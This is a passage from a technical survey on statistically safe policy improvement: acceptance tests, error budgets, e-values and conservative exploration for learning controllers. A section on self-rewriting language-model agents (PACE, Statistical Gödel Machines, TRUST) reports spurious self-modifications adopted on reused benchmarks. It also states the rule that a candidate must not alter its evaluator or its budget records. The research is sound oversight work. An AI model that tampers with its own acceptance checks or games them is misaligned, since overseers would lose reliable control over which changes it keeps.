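
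Their standard for sufficient data is stricter than an average bound that clears the baseline. The algorithm may give a wrong answer with probability at most $\delta$, and it may also decline to answer with probability at most $\delta$. For all three tasks, the worst-case requirement lies between

$$\frac{\sigma^2\ln(1/6\delta)}{2\tau^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{8\sigma^2\ln(2k/\delta)}{\tau^2}$$

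apart from a slightly larger logarithm in the upper limit for existence. Here $\tau$ is the smallest difference between the treatments that the algorithm has to detect, and $\sigma$ limits the noise in comparing one treated person with one untreated person. For ten types, $\sigma^2=0.5$, $\tau=0.2$ and $\delta=0.05$, the range is from 8 to 600 observations of each treatment on each type, or between 160 and 12,000 in total. In both limits, halving the difference quadruples the data.

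The formulas are nearly the same, but they apply under different conditions. To find the best policy, the algorithm needs a clear difference between the treatments for every type. If the treatments are equally good for even one type, no amount of data will identify the better one. To find a better policy, it is enough that one type clearly benefits from the first treatment and another from the second. (The algorithm can also conclude that no better policy exists if the same treatment is clearly better for every type.)

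Establishing that a better policy exists can take even less data, because the evidence from many types adds up. Suppose there are a million types, with one comparison for each. A new treatment helps 50,000 of them and harms the rest by the same amount. The outcomes are so noisy that the treatment appears to help 60 per cent of the types that benefit and half of the others, or about 505,000 types in total. If it helped nobody, the expected number would be at most 500,000, with a standard deviation of 500. The excess is far too large to be chance, so the operator knows that a better policy exists. But only 30,000 of those 505,000 types really benefit, and even the most promising results come mostly from types that the treatment harms, so the operator cannot identify the better policy.

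Bastani and colleagues construct a family of problems and prove that showing a better policy exists takes less data there than finding one. When there are enough types, one observation of each treatment per type is enough to show that a better policy exists, but the number needed to find one keeps growing with the number of types. The proof covers only algorithms that, if they assign a treatment to one type, also assign it to every type with equally strong or stronger evidence in its favour. It is not known whether an algorithm that doesn't follow this rule could close the gap.

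## What happens when the test is repeated throughout learning?

In the building, the learning program proposes a new controller every night, and each one gets its own test at an error level of 5 per cent. Suppose every candidate is exactly as good as the controller in use. Even with new data for each test, the chance of at least one wrong adoption in twenty nights is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent, the same as for twenty independent candidates tested at once. After 100 nights the chance is 99.4 per cent, and in a year the building would change controllers about 18 times without any improvement. If the candidates are all very slightly worse than the controller in use, these figures hardly change, and every switch makes performance slightly worse.

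As learning improves the controller in use, fewer candidates are better than it, so a larger share of replacements are mistakes. Suppose 5 candidates in 100 are better and each has a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, while each of the other 95 has a 5 per cent chance. On average, the system then makes 2.5 good replacements and 4.75 useless or harmful ones, so about two thirds of its replacements are mistakes.

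### Where the extra error comes from

Besides the number of tests, another source of error is testing the same candidate again as the log grows. An operator might test a candidate, see it fail, and test it again on all the data once the log has doubled. If the candidate is only as good as the incumbent, its chance of passing at least one of the two tests is about 8 per cent. This is less than twice the 5 per cent chance for a single test because the second test reuses the data from the first. But if the operator keeps retesting as data arrive, the candidate will eventually pass, because its estimate fluctuates and will at some point be more than 1.645 standard errors above the baseline.

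The third source of error is test data that influence later candidates. If Monday's candidate passes its test, it controls the valve on Tuesday, and Tuesday's data help train the next candidate. If the evaluator then tests the next candidate on a log that still includes Monday's test data, a lucky stretch in those data can affect both the choice of candidate and its score.

The effect of reusing test data depends on what the learner finds out from it. If the learner finds out only whether each candidate passed, there is one possible first candidate, two possible second ones (depending on the first result), four possible third ones, and 1,023 in all over ten tests. Testing each at an error level of 0.05/1,023 keeps the chance of a wrong adoption to at most 5 per cent, whichever of these candidates the learner produces. In the two-action example, a paired test this strict needs about 1,550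 decisions to pass half the time, and all ten tests can use the same log. Ten tests on separate data, each with a tenth of the error level, need about 680 decisions each, or 6,800 in total. Reusing the log is therefore practical if the learner sees only the pass-or-fail results. If it trains on the test episodes, there are too many possible candidates for this correction.

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proves a related result for programs that learn from labelled examples and keep modifying themselves. The standard guarantee that learning works for any source of data holds only if the set of models the program can reach has limited capacity, a measure of how many different patterns the models can fit. The paper therefore proposes accepting a change only if it improves the validation score by a set margin and stays under a cap on capacity.

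### Daedalus and Daedalus2

Daedalus, the incremental version of Thomas and colleagues' 2015 method, keeps a list of accepted policies that at first contains only the initial one. In each round, it collects a fixed number of trajectories (50 in the Mountain Car experiments) with the most promising policy on the list, adds them to the training and test sets, and tests a new candidate.

If the candidate fails, Daedalus keeps the training and test sets and adds to them in the next round. If the candidate passes and looks better than every policy on the list, Daedalus adds it to the list and empties the test set. Until the first adoption, the initial policy produces all the data, so the test results don't affect the training data. An adoption changes which policy runs next and therefore changes the training data. Emptying the test set at that point ensures that no candidate is tested on data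 that helped to shape it.

Daedalus2 leaves out that step, so its test set keeps growing. After the first adoption, the weighted returns are no longer unbiased estimates of a new candidate's value, and the 5 per cent guarantee no longer holds even for a single test. Thomas and colleagues still recommend Daedalus2 because they expect the bias to be small and the extra data to matter more than the bias. They used it in all their incremental experiments, so the low error rates reported earlier are for the version without a proven guarantee. On Mountain Car, with 200 trajectories and either the t-test or the bootstrap, a single batch test led to an average return of about 0.6, while Daedalus2 reached between 0.7 and 0.86. Its later policies collected data in better parts of the task, which gave tighter bounds on even better policies.

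For Daedalus, the guarantee of at most $\delta$ applies to each round. The published paper also limits the chance of accepting at least one policy worse than the baseline in $k$ rounds to $\min\{1,2\delta\}$, which with $\delta=0.05$ would be 10 per cent however long the system ran. This limit is wrong, and Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected it to $\min\{1,k\delta\}$ after a reader pointed out the mistake. The correct limit follows from Boole's inequality, which says that the chance of at least one of several errors is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the errors are related. With the same $\delta$, the limit reaches 100 per cent after twenty rounds, so there is no longer any guarantee. The formula for independent tests would give 64 per cent after twenty rounds, but Thomas notes that it remained unproven for Daedalus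 because the tests share training data.

### A search engine that tests after every query

*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) applies the method to search engines, among other tasks. Each query is a one-decision episode in which the policy chooses a ranking of documents and the user's clicks supply a reward between 0 and 1. After every query, the paper's Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA) updates a candidate policy. It then computes a lower bound on the candidate's value and an upper bound on the value of the policy in use, and switches to the candidate if the lower bound is at least as high as the upper bound. Rereading the log for every test would be too slow, so SEA keeps a running total of reward divided by action probability for each pair of query and ranking.

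Jagerman and colleagues prove that at any one time, SEA avoids deploying a worse policy with probability at least $1-2\delta$. At their setting of $\delta=0.05$, this allows up to a 10 per cent chance of error after each query. Boole's inequality adds these chances together, so its bound on the chance of any error reaches 100 per cent after ten queries, and a search engine may answer millions. SEA also tests repeatedly on a growing log and trains each candidate on that same log. The proof relies on a confidence bound for a policy chosen independently of the data, so strictly it doesn't cover SEA's candidates even at a single moment.

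In practice, the bounds are so conservative that many of these errors may never occur. They use the same kind of concentration inequality as the 2015 method, with an allowance for rare large values. If the policy in use shows some rankings with a probability of only 0.01, a weighted reward can reach 100, and this allowance alone stays above 0.1 for the first 8,600 queries. Jagerman and colleagues report that in text classification and document retrieval, SEA never did worse than the original policy and collected more reward during training than methods that learned only online or only from a fixed log.

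### New data for every test

The simplest fix is to collect new data for each test. *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (Radi, Hanna and colleagues, 2022) did this while training a policy from another controller's data, again on Mountain Car. The data came from a half-trained controller that took a random action 30 per cent of the time. Each round used 300 new trajectories, 20 for training and 280 for computing a bootstrap lower bound on the policy's value. The program could stop and deploy the policy once this bound exceeded the source controller's estimated value, and otherwise continued for up to ten rounds. It was not given the source controller's action probabilities, so it estimated them from the test data.

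Radi and colleagues averaged the results over 40 runs and compared three evaluators. With Double DQN, a standard learning algorithm, the model-based and weighted doubly robust evaluators detected by the fourth round that the new policy was better. Weighted importance sampling never detected an improvement with any of the three learning algorithms, although two of them produced policies that outperformed the source controller. They explain that the learned policy moved steadily away from the source controller, which hurts importance sampling most.

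Using new data for each test prevent earlier results from biasing later ones. But if ten candidates are no better than the current policy and each is tested independently at the 5 per cent level, there is still about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will pass.

### Spending an error budget

To limit the error over a whole run, the operator can treat $\delta$ as a budget and give each test a share. If the number of tests is known, the Bonferroni correction gives equal shares, which for twenty tests are 0.25 per cent each. A system that may run indefinitely needs shares that shrink fast enough for their sum never to exceed $\delta$. One such schedule gives test $k$ an error level of

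$$\alpha_k=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2k^2}$$

because $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots$ adds up to $\pi^2/6$. With $\delta=0.05$, the first test gets 3.04 per cent, the second 0.76 per cent and the twentieth 0.0076 per cent. Another is $\delta/[k(k+1)]$, which starts at 2.5 per cent and falls to 0.012 per cent by the twentieth test. By Boole's inequality, the chance of even one wrong adoption is then at most 5 per cent, however many tests follow. Each test must still be valid given everything that happened before it, so a budget does not repair a test whose data shaped the candidate.

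*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) adds rules for tracking the error budget. The software must reserve a test's share of the budget before it looks at the data. Failed and interrupted tests also use up their shares, and restarting the program must not reset the count. The candidate must not be able to change the evaluator or the record of shares used.

The budget makes later improvements harder to detect. Wu and colleagues calculated the effect for a candidate whose outcomes are $+1$ or $-1$, with an average gain of 0.10, using at most 512 observations per test. At an error level of 5 per cent, their test accepts this candidate 29 per cent of the time. At the tenth test's share of the budget, it accepts the candidate less than 5 per cent of the time, and no test with that much data could accept it more than 15 per cent of the time. They also prove that if the strength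 of the evidence in each test stays below a fixed limit, the expected number of adoptions over the system's life is finite. Replacement then eventually stops, even if the learner is still finding better controllers. The operator can postpone this by collecting more data for each later test.

### Evidence that allows constant checking

E-values allow the same candidate to be tested repeatedly. An e-value is a non-negative number computed from the data, and its expected value is at most 1 if the candidate is no better than the baseline. A large e-value is therefore evidence that the candidate is better, just as turning a stake of 1 into a large sum is evidence that a game favours the gambler.

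For the two-action example, the bet can use the paired differences $D_i=(w_i-1)R_i$ from the previous section:

$$E_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+\lambda D_i)$$

The stake $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1, fixed before the data arrive. With $\lambda=0.1$, a successful B has a difference of 3.5 and multiplies the e-value by 1.35. A successful A has a difference of −0.875 and multiplies it by 0.9125, and a failure leaves it unchanged. If the log contains a successful B, a successful A, a failure and another successful B, in that order, the e-value goes from 1 to 1.35, falls to 1.23, stays at 1.23 after the failure, and rises to 1.66. The e-value can never fall below zero because returns lie between 0 and 1, so every difference is at least −1.

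The operator adopts the candidate as soon as the e-value reaches $1/\alpha$, or 20 for an error level of 5 per cent. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, Ville's inequality says the e-value has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who started with 1 and stopped on reaching 20 would have an expected fortune above 1, which is impossible in a game without an advantage. The test is therefore anytime-valid, meaning the error level holds however often the operator checks and whenever they stop.

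A confidence sequence does the same for a lower bound, giving a new bound after every observation. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the bounds are below the true value at once. One way to build the sequence is to run a separate bet against each possible size of improvement and report the smallest size that no bet has yet ruled out.

The e-value needs more data than a paired test with a fixed sample size. The next table gives the number of decisions each needs in the two-action example, with $\lambda=0.1$ for the e-value. The fixed test passes half the time at the number shown, assuming normally distributed estimates, and the e-value typically reaches its threshold at the number shown for it.

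| Use of the 5 per cent error level | Level for this test | Decisions, fixed sample size | E-value threshold | Decisions, e-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test only | 5% | 277 | 20 | 556 |
| First test of the endless schedule | 3.04% | 360 | 33 | 648 |
| One of twenty equal shares | 0.25% | 805 | 400 | 1,112 |
| Twentieth test of the endless schedule | 0.0076% | 1,466 | 13,160 | 1,760 |

For a single test, checking constantly takes about twice as much data. At the strictest level it takes only a fifth more, and a much better candidate will pass early. But the e-value doesn't solve the other two problems. Each new candidate needs its own share of the budget and an e-value that starts again at 1. The data used to test a candidate also must not have influenced its selection.

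### The moving baseline

Even a valid test can allow a slow decline. An operator may accept a candidate that is up to 1 per cent worse than the controller in use, perhaps because it is cheaper to run or because proving a strict improvement would take too long. If every replacement uses the whole allowance, fifty of them leave

$$0.99^{50}=0.605$$

or about 60 per cent of the original value. No single step broke the rule. Wu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jean Feng and colleagues that examined this in medical software, where it is called bio-creep: each update is almost as good as the version before it, and the product gets steadily worse.

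Testing against the original policy prevents this decline. If every candidate must reach at least 99 per cent of the original policy's value, so must the fiftieth controller. But a fixed baseline becomes a weak standard as the system improves. Once learning has raised the two-action system from 0.54 to 0.70, a candidate worth 0.60 can still pass.

Testing each candidate against the controller currently in use catches that drop. Wu and colleagues show that if the test requires a strict improvement and an error budget covers the whole run, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the system's value never decreases. This assumes that the performance measure and the conditions stay the same. A constant 5 per cent error rate per test does not guarantee this, because slightly worse candidates pass almost as often as candidates of equal value.

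An operator can require a candidate to beat the original controller and to be no worse than the latest incumbent by more than a small tolerance. Because the candidate must pass both tests, each can use the full error level. A candidate worse than the original can take over only if it passes the test against the original by mistake, whatever the other test shows. Data on the original are hard to get once it has stopped running. Its recorded average may be out of date, and estimates from reweighting a later controller's log become less precise the more the two controllers differ.

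### Programs that rewrite themselves

Since 2025, several researchers have built acceptance tests for self-improving agents, which are programs built around a language model that change their own prompts, tools or code and keep the changes that raise their score. A bad answer on a benchmark task harms nobody, so these tests can run both versions directly and don't need off-policy evaluation or importance weights. The building's operator can't run an untested controller this way, but could use the same sequential methods with weighted returns, as in the e-value example.

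*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured what happens without such a test. Agents using small language models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) proposed one change to their own prompt per round and kept it if it did better on the same 40 mathematics problems. When the models' answers included some randomness and no large improvement was available, the agents adopted 13 to 21 changes per run. In a separate check on 120 problems, 72 to 100 per cent of the adopted changes showed no benefit. The smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points.

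PACE replaces this rule with an e-value. The program runs both versions on the same problems and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. Each problem that only the new version solves counts as a win and multiplies the e-value by 1.5. Each that only the old version solves counts as a loss and multiplies it by 0.5. A new version passes after eight wins in a row, or after ten wins and one loss. With these multipliers, the e-value tends to grow only if the new version wins more than 63 per cent of the problems on which the two differ. A version that wins 60 per cent of them has less than a 50 per cent chance of ever passing.

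In the same random setting, PACE adopted fewer than one change per run, and performance stayed about level. When ZayxShawn planted one large improvement among the proposals, PACE found it in all five runs and adopted nothing else. A paired test with a fixed number of problems did equally well there. The 5 per cent guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so twenty useless candidates could still produce one wrong adoption on average. Every round also reuses the same 40 problems, and ZayxShawn leaves the effect of this to experiment.

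Wu and colleagues limit the chance that a run includes even one change that is not an improvement. Their method is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful, but it accepts statistical evidence instead of proof, with an error budget and new random draws for each test. In one experiment, they ran the program 2,000 times, and in each run it adjusted the settings of a numerical method over 40 rounds. When it adopted any change that looked better on eight tasks, 76.5 per cent of the runs included a change that was not an improvement. With the statistical test, none of the runs did, but the test needed about nine times as many comparisons.

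A separate 5 per cent test for each candidate also made no errors in that experiment, with a slightly smaller drawback. In four simulations where separate tests did make errors, the budget cut the share of runs with an error from between 3 and 4 per cent to 0.2 per cent or less. Nearly all the errors it prevented were changes that had no effect rather than harmful ones, and the program with the budget ended with lower performance each time. The budget's strict guarantee covers the whole run, but in these simulations the performance lost by missing useful changes exceeded the losses it prevented.

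Wu and colleagues also tested an image classifier that retrained itself. Each test used 25,000 paired comparisons. The first new version was 11.9 percentage points more accurate, and the program adopted it. The second scored 0.4 points higher on the development data but showed no gain in the test, so the program kept the first.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on this approach. The test computes a confidence sequence for the gain from each change and subtracts an allowance for the way the change alters the agent's own data. The agent adopts the change if the result is above a small negative tolerance, so repeated losses remain possible. A certificate records the result of each decision and the error budget it used. Sengupta says that the parts are sound individually but that nobody has proved the combination safe. Two agents built on this design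 solved 28 and 34 of 52 software problems, up from 24 and 29, but Sengupta left the test out of those runs to save time, so the improvement is not evidence for the test.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents TRUST, a method that limits the expected share of bad updates among those the agent accepts to 30 per cent. This allows more mistakes when there are more successes. An update counts as bad only if it lowers the score by at least 10 percentage points. If the 30 per cent is divided equally among 30 planned rounds, the first test has an error level of 1 per cent. After one adoption, the next test's level rises to 2 per cent, which makes it easier to pass. A language model adjusts the shares, giving more to promising changes. To allow for reused examples, TRUST raises the standard of evidence in proportion to the chance that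 an example has appeared before. The guarantee holds only if this correction is large enough, and Gao and colleagues have no method for calculating its exact size from the data.

| Test | What it limits | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | Chance of adopting each non-improving candidate, 5% | Same 40 problems every round, no correction |
| Statistical Gödel Machines | Chance of any non-improving adoption in the whole run, 5% | New random draws for each test |
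| Sengupta's test | Intended to limit errors over the whole run, but unproved | Both versions run on the same tasks, with a correction for changes the update causes |
| TRUST | Expected share of accepted updates that lose 10 points or more, 30% | Reused examples, with a correction |

Gao and colleagues compared their method, TRUST, with PACE, two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine and an unguarded agent that kept every change that scored higher. They used three benchmarks and two language models, and ran each combination five times for 30 rounds. Of the updates that the unguarded agent accepted, 45.6 per cent were no improvement, compared with 2.8 per cent for TRUST. One version of the Statistical Gödel Machine never accepted an update and the other accepted only three, partly because the validation set had only 200 examples. Even at a full 5 per cent error level, the simple bound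 in the less strict version would require a measured gain of at least 17 points, and the error budget raises this further.

The methods differed much less in their final scores than in their error rates. Averaged over the six combinations, the gain was 24.8 points for Gao and colleagues' method, 23.6 for the unguarded agent and 22.4 for PACE. The unguarded agent accepted many useless changes but also far more of the good ones. But its largest fall from an earlier score averaged 5.0 points, compared with 0.05 for TRUST.

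## May the learner run a worse controller if its total performance stays acceptable?

The tests described so far judge one candidate at a time, and a candidate that fails never runs. Conservative exploration is a looser rule. It lets the learner run a controller that is worse than the baseline, or one whose value is almost unknown, as long as the total over all episodes stays close to what the baseline would have earned. The baseline here is a fixed reference policy $\pi_b$, usually the original controller. After every episode $k$, the following must hold:

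$$\sum_{l=1}^{k}V(\pi_l)\;\geq\;(1-\alpha)\,k\,V(\pi_b)$$

where $\pi_l$ is the policy that ran in episode $l$ and $\alpha$ is the share of the baseline's performance that the operator is willing to lose. (It has nothing to do with the error levels $\alpha_k$ in the previous section.) The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the condition holds after every episode. Operators often know $V(\pi_b)$ well because, as *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) points out, the baseline is a company's existing strategy and has already produced a lot of data.

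Suppose the baseline has a return of 10 per episode, returns are never negative and $\alpha=0.1$. The learner must then average at least 9 per episode. Each baseline episode adds 1 to a reserve above that minimum, and an episode with zero return uses up 9. After nine baseline episodes, the learner can therefore run one episode with zero return, which leaves the total at 90, exactly the minimum for ten episodes. A controller with a return of 8 uses up only 1 per episode, so the learner could alternate it with the baseline indefinitely. A controller with a return of 9.5 adds 0.5 to the reserve per episode, although it is worse than the baseline.

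These losses give the learner data that the baseline would never produce. For example, with enough reserve, it could try heating the building at four in the morning. Future gains don't count toward the reserve, so the learner has to start with the baseline or with a policy that it already knows has a value of at least 9.

### Which losses can a reserve cover?

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, introduced the idea with a fictional company that wants to try new content on its website. The manager can afford to lose at most 10 per cent of revenue at any point, because the company needs the cash to operate. A reserve suits this case because money earned on Monday can cover a loss on Tuesday. In a hospital, good results for nine patients on the usual treatment can't make up for harm to a tenth, so a reserve is unsuitable there.

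The reserve can also become too large. If the learner finds a controller worth 14 and runs it for 1,000 episodes, each episode adds 5 to the reserve. The learner could then run 555 episodes worth 0 in a row without violating the condition. A test against the latest incumbent would aim to reject the controller that produces such episodes.

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, address both problems by giving each episode its own exploration budget. They also replace the fixed baseline with a cautious policy that the algorithm re-estimates from all the data so far. The algorithm overrides the learner's exploration when necessary to stay within the budget. On a sepsis task and an HIV task, they report good performance compared with the baseline for every patient.

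Other methods set limits for each action or episode. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the expected reward of every action to be at least $(1-\alpha)$ times the baseline's. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) mixes an exploration policy with a baseline so that all constraints hold in every episode. In the example, choosing the baseline at random 90 per cent of the time has an expected value of at least 9 per episode, whatever the other policy does. But if each episode is a patient, about one patient in ten still gets the untested treatment.

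The condition also depends on where the reward scale puts zero. If the baseline is worth −10, as it might be with the hotel's comfort reward, the condition requires an average of at least −9, and the baseline itself fails. Adding 100 to every return makes the baseline worth 90 and the minimum 81. That minimum is −19 on the original scale, so the learner may do almost twice as badly as the baseline. Adding 1,000 instead would allow −109. An absolute limit on the shortfall from the baseline avoids this problem. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) keeps the expected total loss relative to a fixed baseline below an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

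### From websites to sequences of decisions

Wu and colleagues studied bandits, problems in which the learner repeatedly chooses among a few actions with unknown average rewards, and no choice affects later ones. A standard algorithm, UCB, computes an upper confidence bound on each action's average reward and picks the action with the highest bound. This optimism makes it try actions it knows little about. Conservative UCB, the version by Wu and colleagues, lets UCB propose an action $J_t$ and then estimates the reserve pessimistically:

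$$\xi_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\lambda_{I_s}+\lambda_{J_t}-(1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_0$$

Here $I_s$ is the action taken in round $s$, $\lambda_i$ is the lower confidence bound on the average reward of action $i$, and $\mu_0$ is the default action's average reward. If $\xi_t$ is at least zero, the algorithm takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the default, which adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to the reserve.

The usual measure of what this caution costs is regret, the difference between what the best action would have earned and what the learner's actions earned on average. Wu and colleagues compare their algorithm with a simpler one, BudgetFirst, which runs only the default until the reserve can cover the worst possible learning phase. This multiplies the regret by a factor of order $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 20 for $\alpha=0.1$ and $\mu_0=0.5$. Conservative UCB only adds a term to the ordinary regret.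 With $K$ alternatives to the default and $n$ rounds, its regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{nKL}+\frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

where $L$ grows very slowly with $n$. In simulations with a default worth 0.5, one alternative worth 0.6 and three worth 0.4, its average regret was eventually almost as low as that of plain UCB. It made little difference whether the algorithm knew the default's value at the start.

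Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on regret. For four alternatives, 10,000 rounds and a default worth 0.5, any algorithm that satisfies the condition at $\alpha=0.1$ has an expected regret of at least 28 on some problem. This figure comes from the ordinary difficulty of learning, but at $\alpha=0.001$ the safety condition raises it to 155. The proof uses the condition only after the last round, so relaxing it in earlier rounds would not remove the bound. In their simulations, however, an algorithm that could lose more in early rounds did clearly better. *Three Worlds* cites a 2021 work that extends upper and lower bounds of this kind to reinforcement learning.

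When decisions come in sequence, an action can look harmless and still lead to a state from which even the baseline recovers slowly, so the choice of what to include in the learner's total matters. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) uses the values of the policies, as in the formula at the start of this section, because even the best policy can have an unlucky run and violate a condition on received rewards. A company that follows this rule can therefore still lose more than 10 per cent of its revenue through bad luck. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) does set the condition on received rewards, but for bandits whose default action gives a known, constant reward.

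CUCBVI is Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm for episodes of fixed length. At the start of each episode, it computes a set of plausible models and finds the policy with the highest value in any of them. It then computes the lowest value across these models for this policy and for every earlier one. If the sum of these lowest values is at least $(1-\alpha)$ of the baseline's total, CUCBVI runs the new policy. Otherwise it runs the baseline, and the data from that episode still improve the model.

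The number of baseline episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total number of steps, but the bound also contains the fifth power of the episode's length. For a day of 288 steps, this factor alone is about two trillion, so the building's operator cannot use the bound to estimate how soon exploration could begin.

Garcelon and colleagues also have a version for systems that never restart, CUCRL2. They tested it on a small inventory problem in which a manager orders stock once a month, over 70,000 monthly decisions (more than 5,800 years). The baseline earned 0.565 per month and the best policy 0.603. CUCRL2 never violated the condition in the first 15,000 steps, while its unconstrained counterpart often did, especially when $\alpha$ was small. CUCRL2 followed the baseline at first, then alternated between it and new policies, and finally behaved like the unconstrained algorithm.

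### COPTIMIST, step by step

CUCBVI needs a model of the system, which Daoudi and colleagues wanted to avoid. Their algorithm, COPTIMIST, keeps CUCBVI's optimistic choice and pessimistic check but uses importance sampling to estimate values. In episode $k$ it does the following:

1. It estimates the value of each available policy from all $k-1$ earlier episodes by multiple importance sampling with capped weights. The cap rises as the log grows.
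2. It adds a margin $\beta_k(\pi)$ for uncertainty to each estimate and selects the policy with the highest sum.
3. It subtracts the margin from the estimates of the selected policy and of every new policy it has already run. It counts baseline episodes at their known value. If the total is at least $(1-\alpha)kV(\pi_b)$, the selected policy passes.
4. It runs the selected policy if it passed and the baseline if it didn't, and adds the episode to the log.

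The same log can both select a policy and check it because the margins allow for every policy the algorithm might select. They also allow for repeated checks, with an error level that shrinks roughly with the square of the episode number, like the endless schedule in the previous section. When the mean squared weight $d$ is finite, the margin is

$$\beta_k(\pi)=\left(\sqrt2+\tfrac43\right)R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(1/\delta_k)}{k-1}}$$

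where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible return and $\delta_k$ is the error level for that episode.

With returns up to 1, 100 candidate policies, an overall error level of 0.05 and a mean squared weight of 2, the margin is 0.58 after 1,000 episodes and still 0.20 after 10,000. The optimistic choice makes this worse because it favours policies with large margins, which do worst in the pessimistic check.

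Importance weights would normally be useless for long episodes, as in the ten-decision example. COPTIMIST can avoid this by randomising only once per episode. In the building, the computer could draw one of the heating formula's constants at random each midnight and keep it all day. The weight would then depend only on how likely each policy was to draw that constant, however many valve decisions followed. The formula could stay deterministic.

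This works for small changes. If two policies draw the constant from normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and with means a distance $m$ apart, the mean squared weight is $e^{m^2/\sigma^2}$. It is 1.3 when the means are half a standard deviation apart and 55 when they are two standard deviations apart.

Daoudi and colleagues prove that COPTIMIST satisfies the condition after every episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the mean squared weights are bounded, its regret over $K$ episodes is, apart from logarithms, of order

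$$\sqrt K+\frac{\Delta_b}{\alpha V(\pi_b)\,(\alpha V(\pi_b)+\Delta_b)}$$

where $\Delta_b$ is the gap between the best policy's value and the baseline's. The first term grows at the same rate as the regret of OPTIMIST, the algorithm without the safety check. The second comes from the episodes in which the baseline runs. The proof assumes that the baseline is not already the best policy, because otherwise nothing might ever pass at small values of $\alpha$. If the policies form a continuous range, their parameters must lie within fixed limits, and a small change in them must cause only a small change in value. The bounded distance from past policies, described earlier, is the hardest assumption to meet in practice.

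### What the experiments needed

Daoudi and colleagues first compared COPTIMIST with CUCBVI on a grid of three by four squares. The learner had ten steps to reach a goal worth 0.5 and avoid a trap worth −1. At $\alpha=0.1$, neither algorithm violated the condition, and CUCBVI had less regret. This is weak evidence for COPTIMIST, because every policy it could choose was built around the optimal one and differed only in how often it followed it. The trap's negative reward also breaks the theory's assumption that returns are never negative. (A capped estimate can then be too high.)

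On a continuous version of Mountain Car, the margins were so wide that Daoudi and colleagues limited them by hand. They first set the limit at 100, and learning took more than 5,000 episodes. The algorithm found good policies but rarely ran them, because it subtracted the margin from their estimated returns. The baseline's return was 17 and $\alpha$ was 0.5, so the learner had to average 8.5. With a margin of 100, a policy with an estimated return of 60 counts as −40, and the learner needs about six baseline episodes to offset running it once. With a margin of 20, the same policy counts as 40 and adds to the reserve.

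Daoudi and colleagues then lowered the limit to 20. COPTIMIST learned almost as well as OPTIMIST and still never violated the condition, whereas OPTIMIST violated it for a time. They take this as a sign that the original margins may be larger than necessary. That is plausible, but the proof no longer applies when the margin is chosen by hand, and a condition that lets the learner lose half the baseline's performance is not hard to satisfy. The regret bound was no use here either, because the importance weights could be enormous. One of the policy's two random parameters had a variance of 3 and a mean that could be anywhere from 0 to 20, and for policies at opposite ends of that range, the mean squared weight is about $10^{58}$.

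For larger problems, Daoudi and colleagues keep the same structure but let any learning algorithm propose the policy and use fitted Q-evaluation to estimate its value. They bootstrap the estimate, or train several value functions on different parts of the data, and use the spread of the results to compute a pessimistic value.

Daoudi and colleagues tested the first approach with DQN, a standard learning algorithm, on CartPole, where the learner balances a pole on a moving cart. The learner stayed close to the baseline's performance at first and later reached the maximum reward. Without the check, DQN fell far short of the condition at the start. They tested the second approach with five value functions on two simulated robots, Cheetah and Hopper, and allowed a loss of 20 per cent. The estimates were still too high after the program made them pessimistic, so they had to tighten the condition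 by replacing $\alpha$ with $\alpha_r\alpha$, where $\alpha_r$ is between 0 and 1. Setting $\alpha_r$ to 0.5, for example, would require 90 per cent of the baseline's performance instead of 80.

With this change, the learner was safe "most of the time" on the simulated robots, in results averaged over only three runs. The penalty for disagreement among the value functions was set lower on Hopper than on Cheetah, because Hopper needed more exploration. An operator who adjusts the penalty until learning works can't also rely on it to limit the error rate. However, the baseline's data were good enough that the cautious learner sometimes improved faster than the unconstrained one.

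### Changing the controller less often

COPTIMIST may select a new policy in every episode, and many bandit algorithms may change their choice in every round. Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, explain that this is a problem for online platforms because they have to collect responses and update their choices almost in real time. The data are also harder to use afterwards. An action with an unlucky start gets fewer further trials, so its average in the log may stay below its true value. Keeping a policy fixed for a while avoids this bias and leaves an evaluator fewer old policies to store and reweight.

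Their algorithm, SafePE, works in phases for problems with a default action and $K$ alternatives. Before each phase, it plans how often to take each action, spreading the trials as evenly as it can while keeping the expected reward above the required share of the default's. It cautiously assumes that each alternative's reward is at the bottom of its confidence interval from the previous phase. It takes the default first to build the reserve, then takes each alternative in a single block. At the end of the phase, it drops alternatives that are clearly worse than the best. It never drops the default, but the default's share falls to zero once the alternatives have proved good enough.

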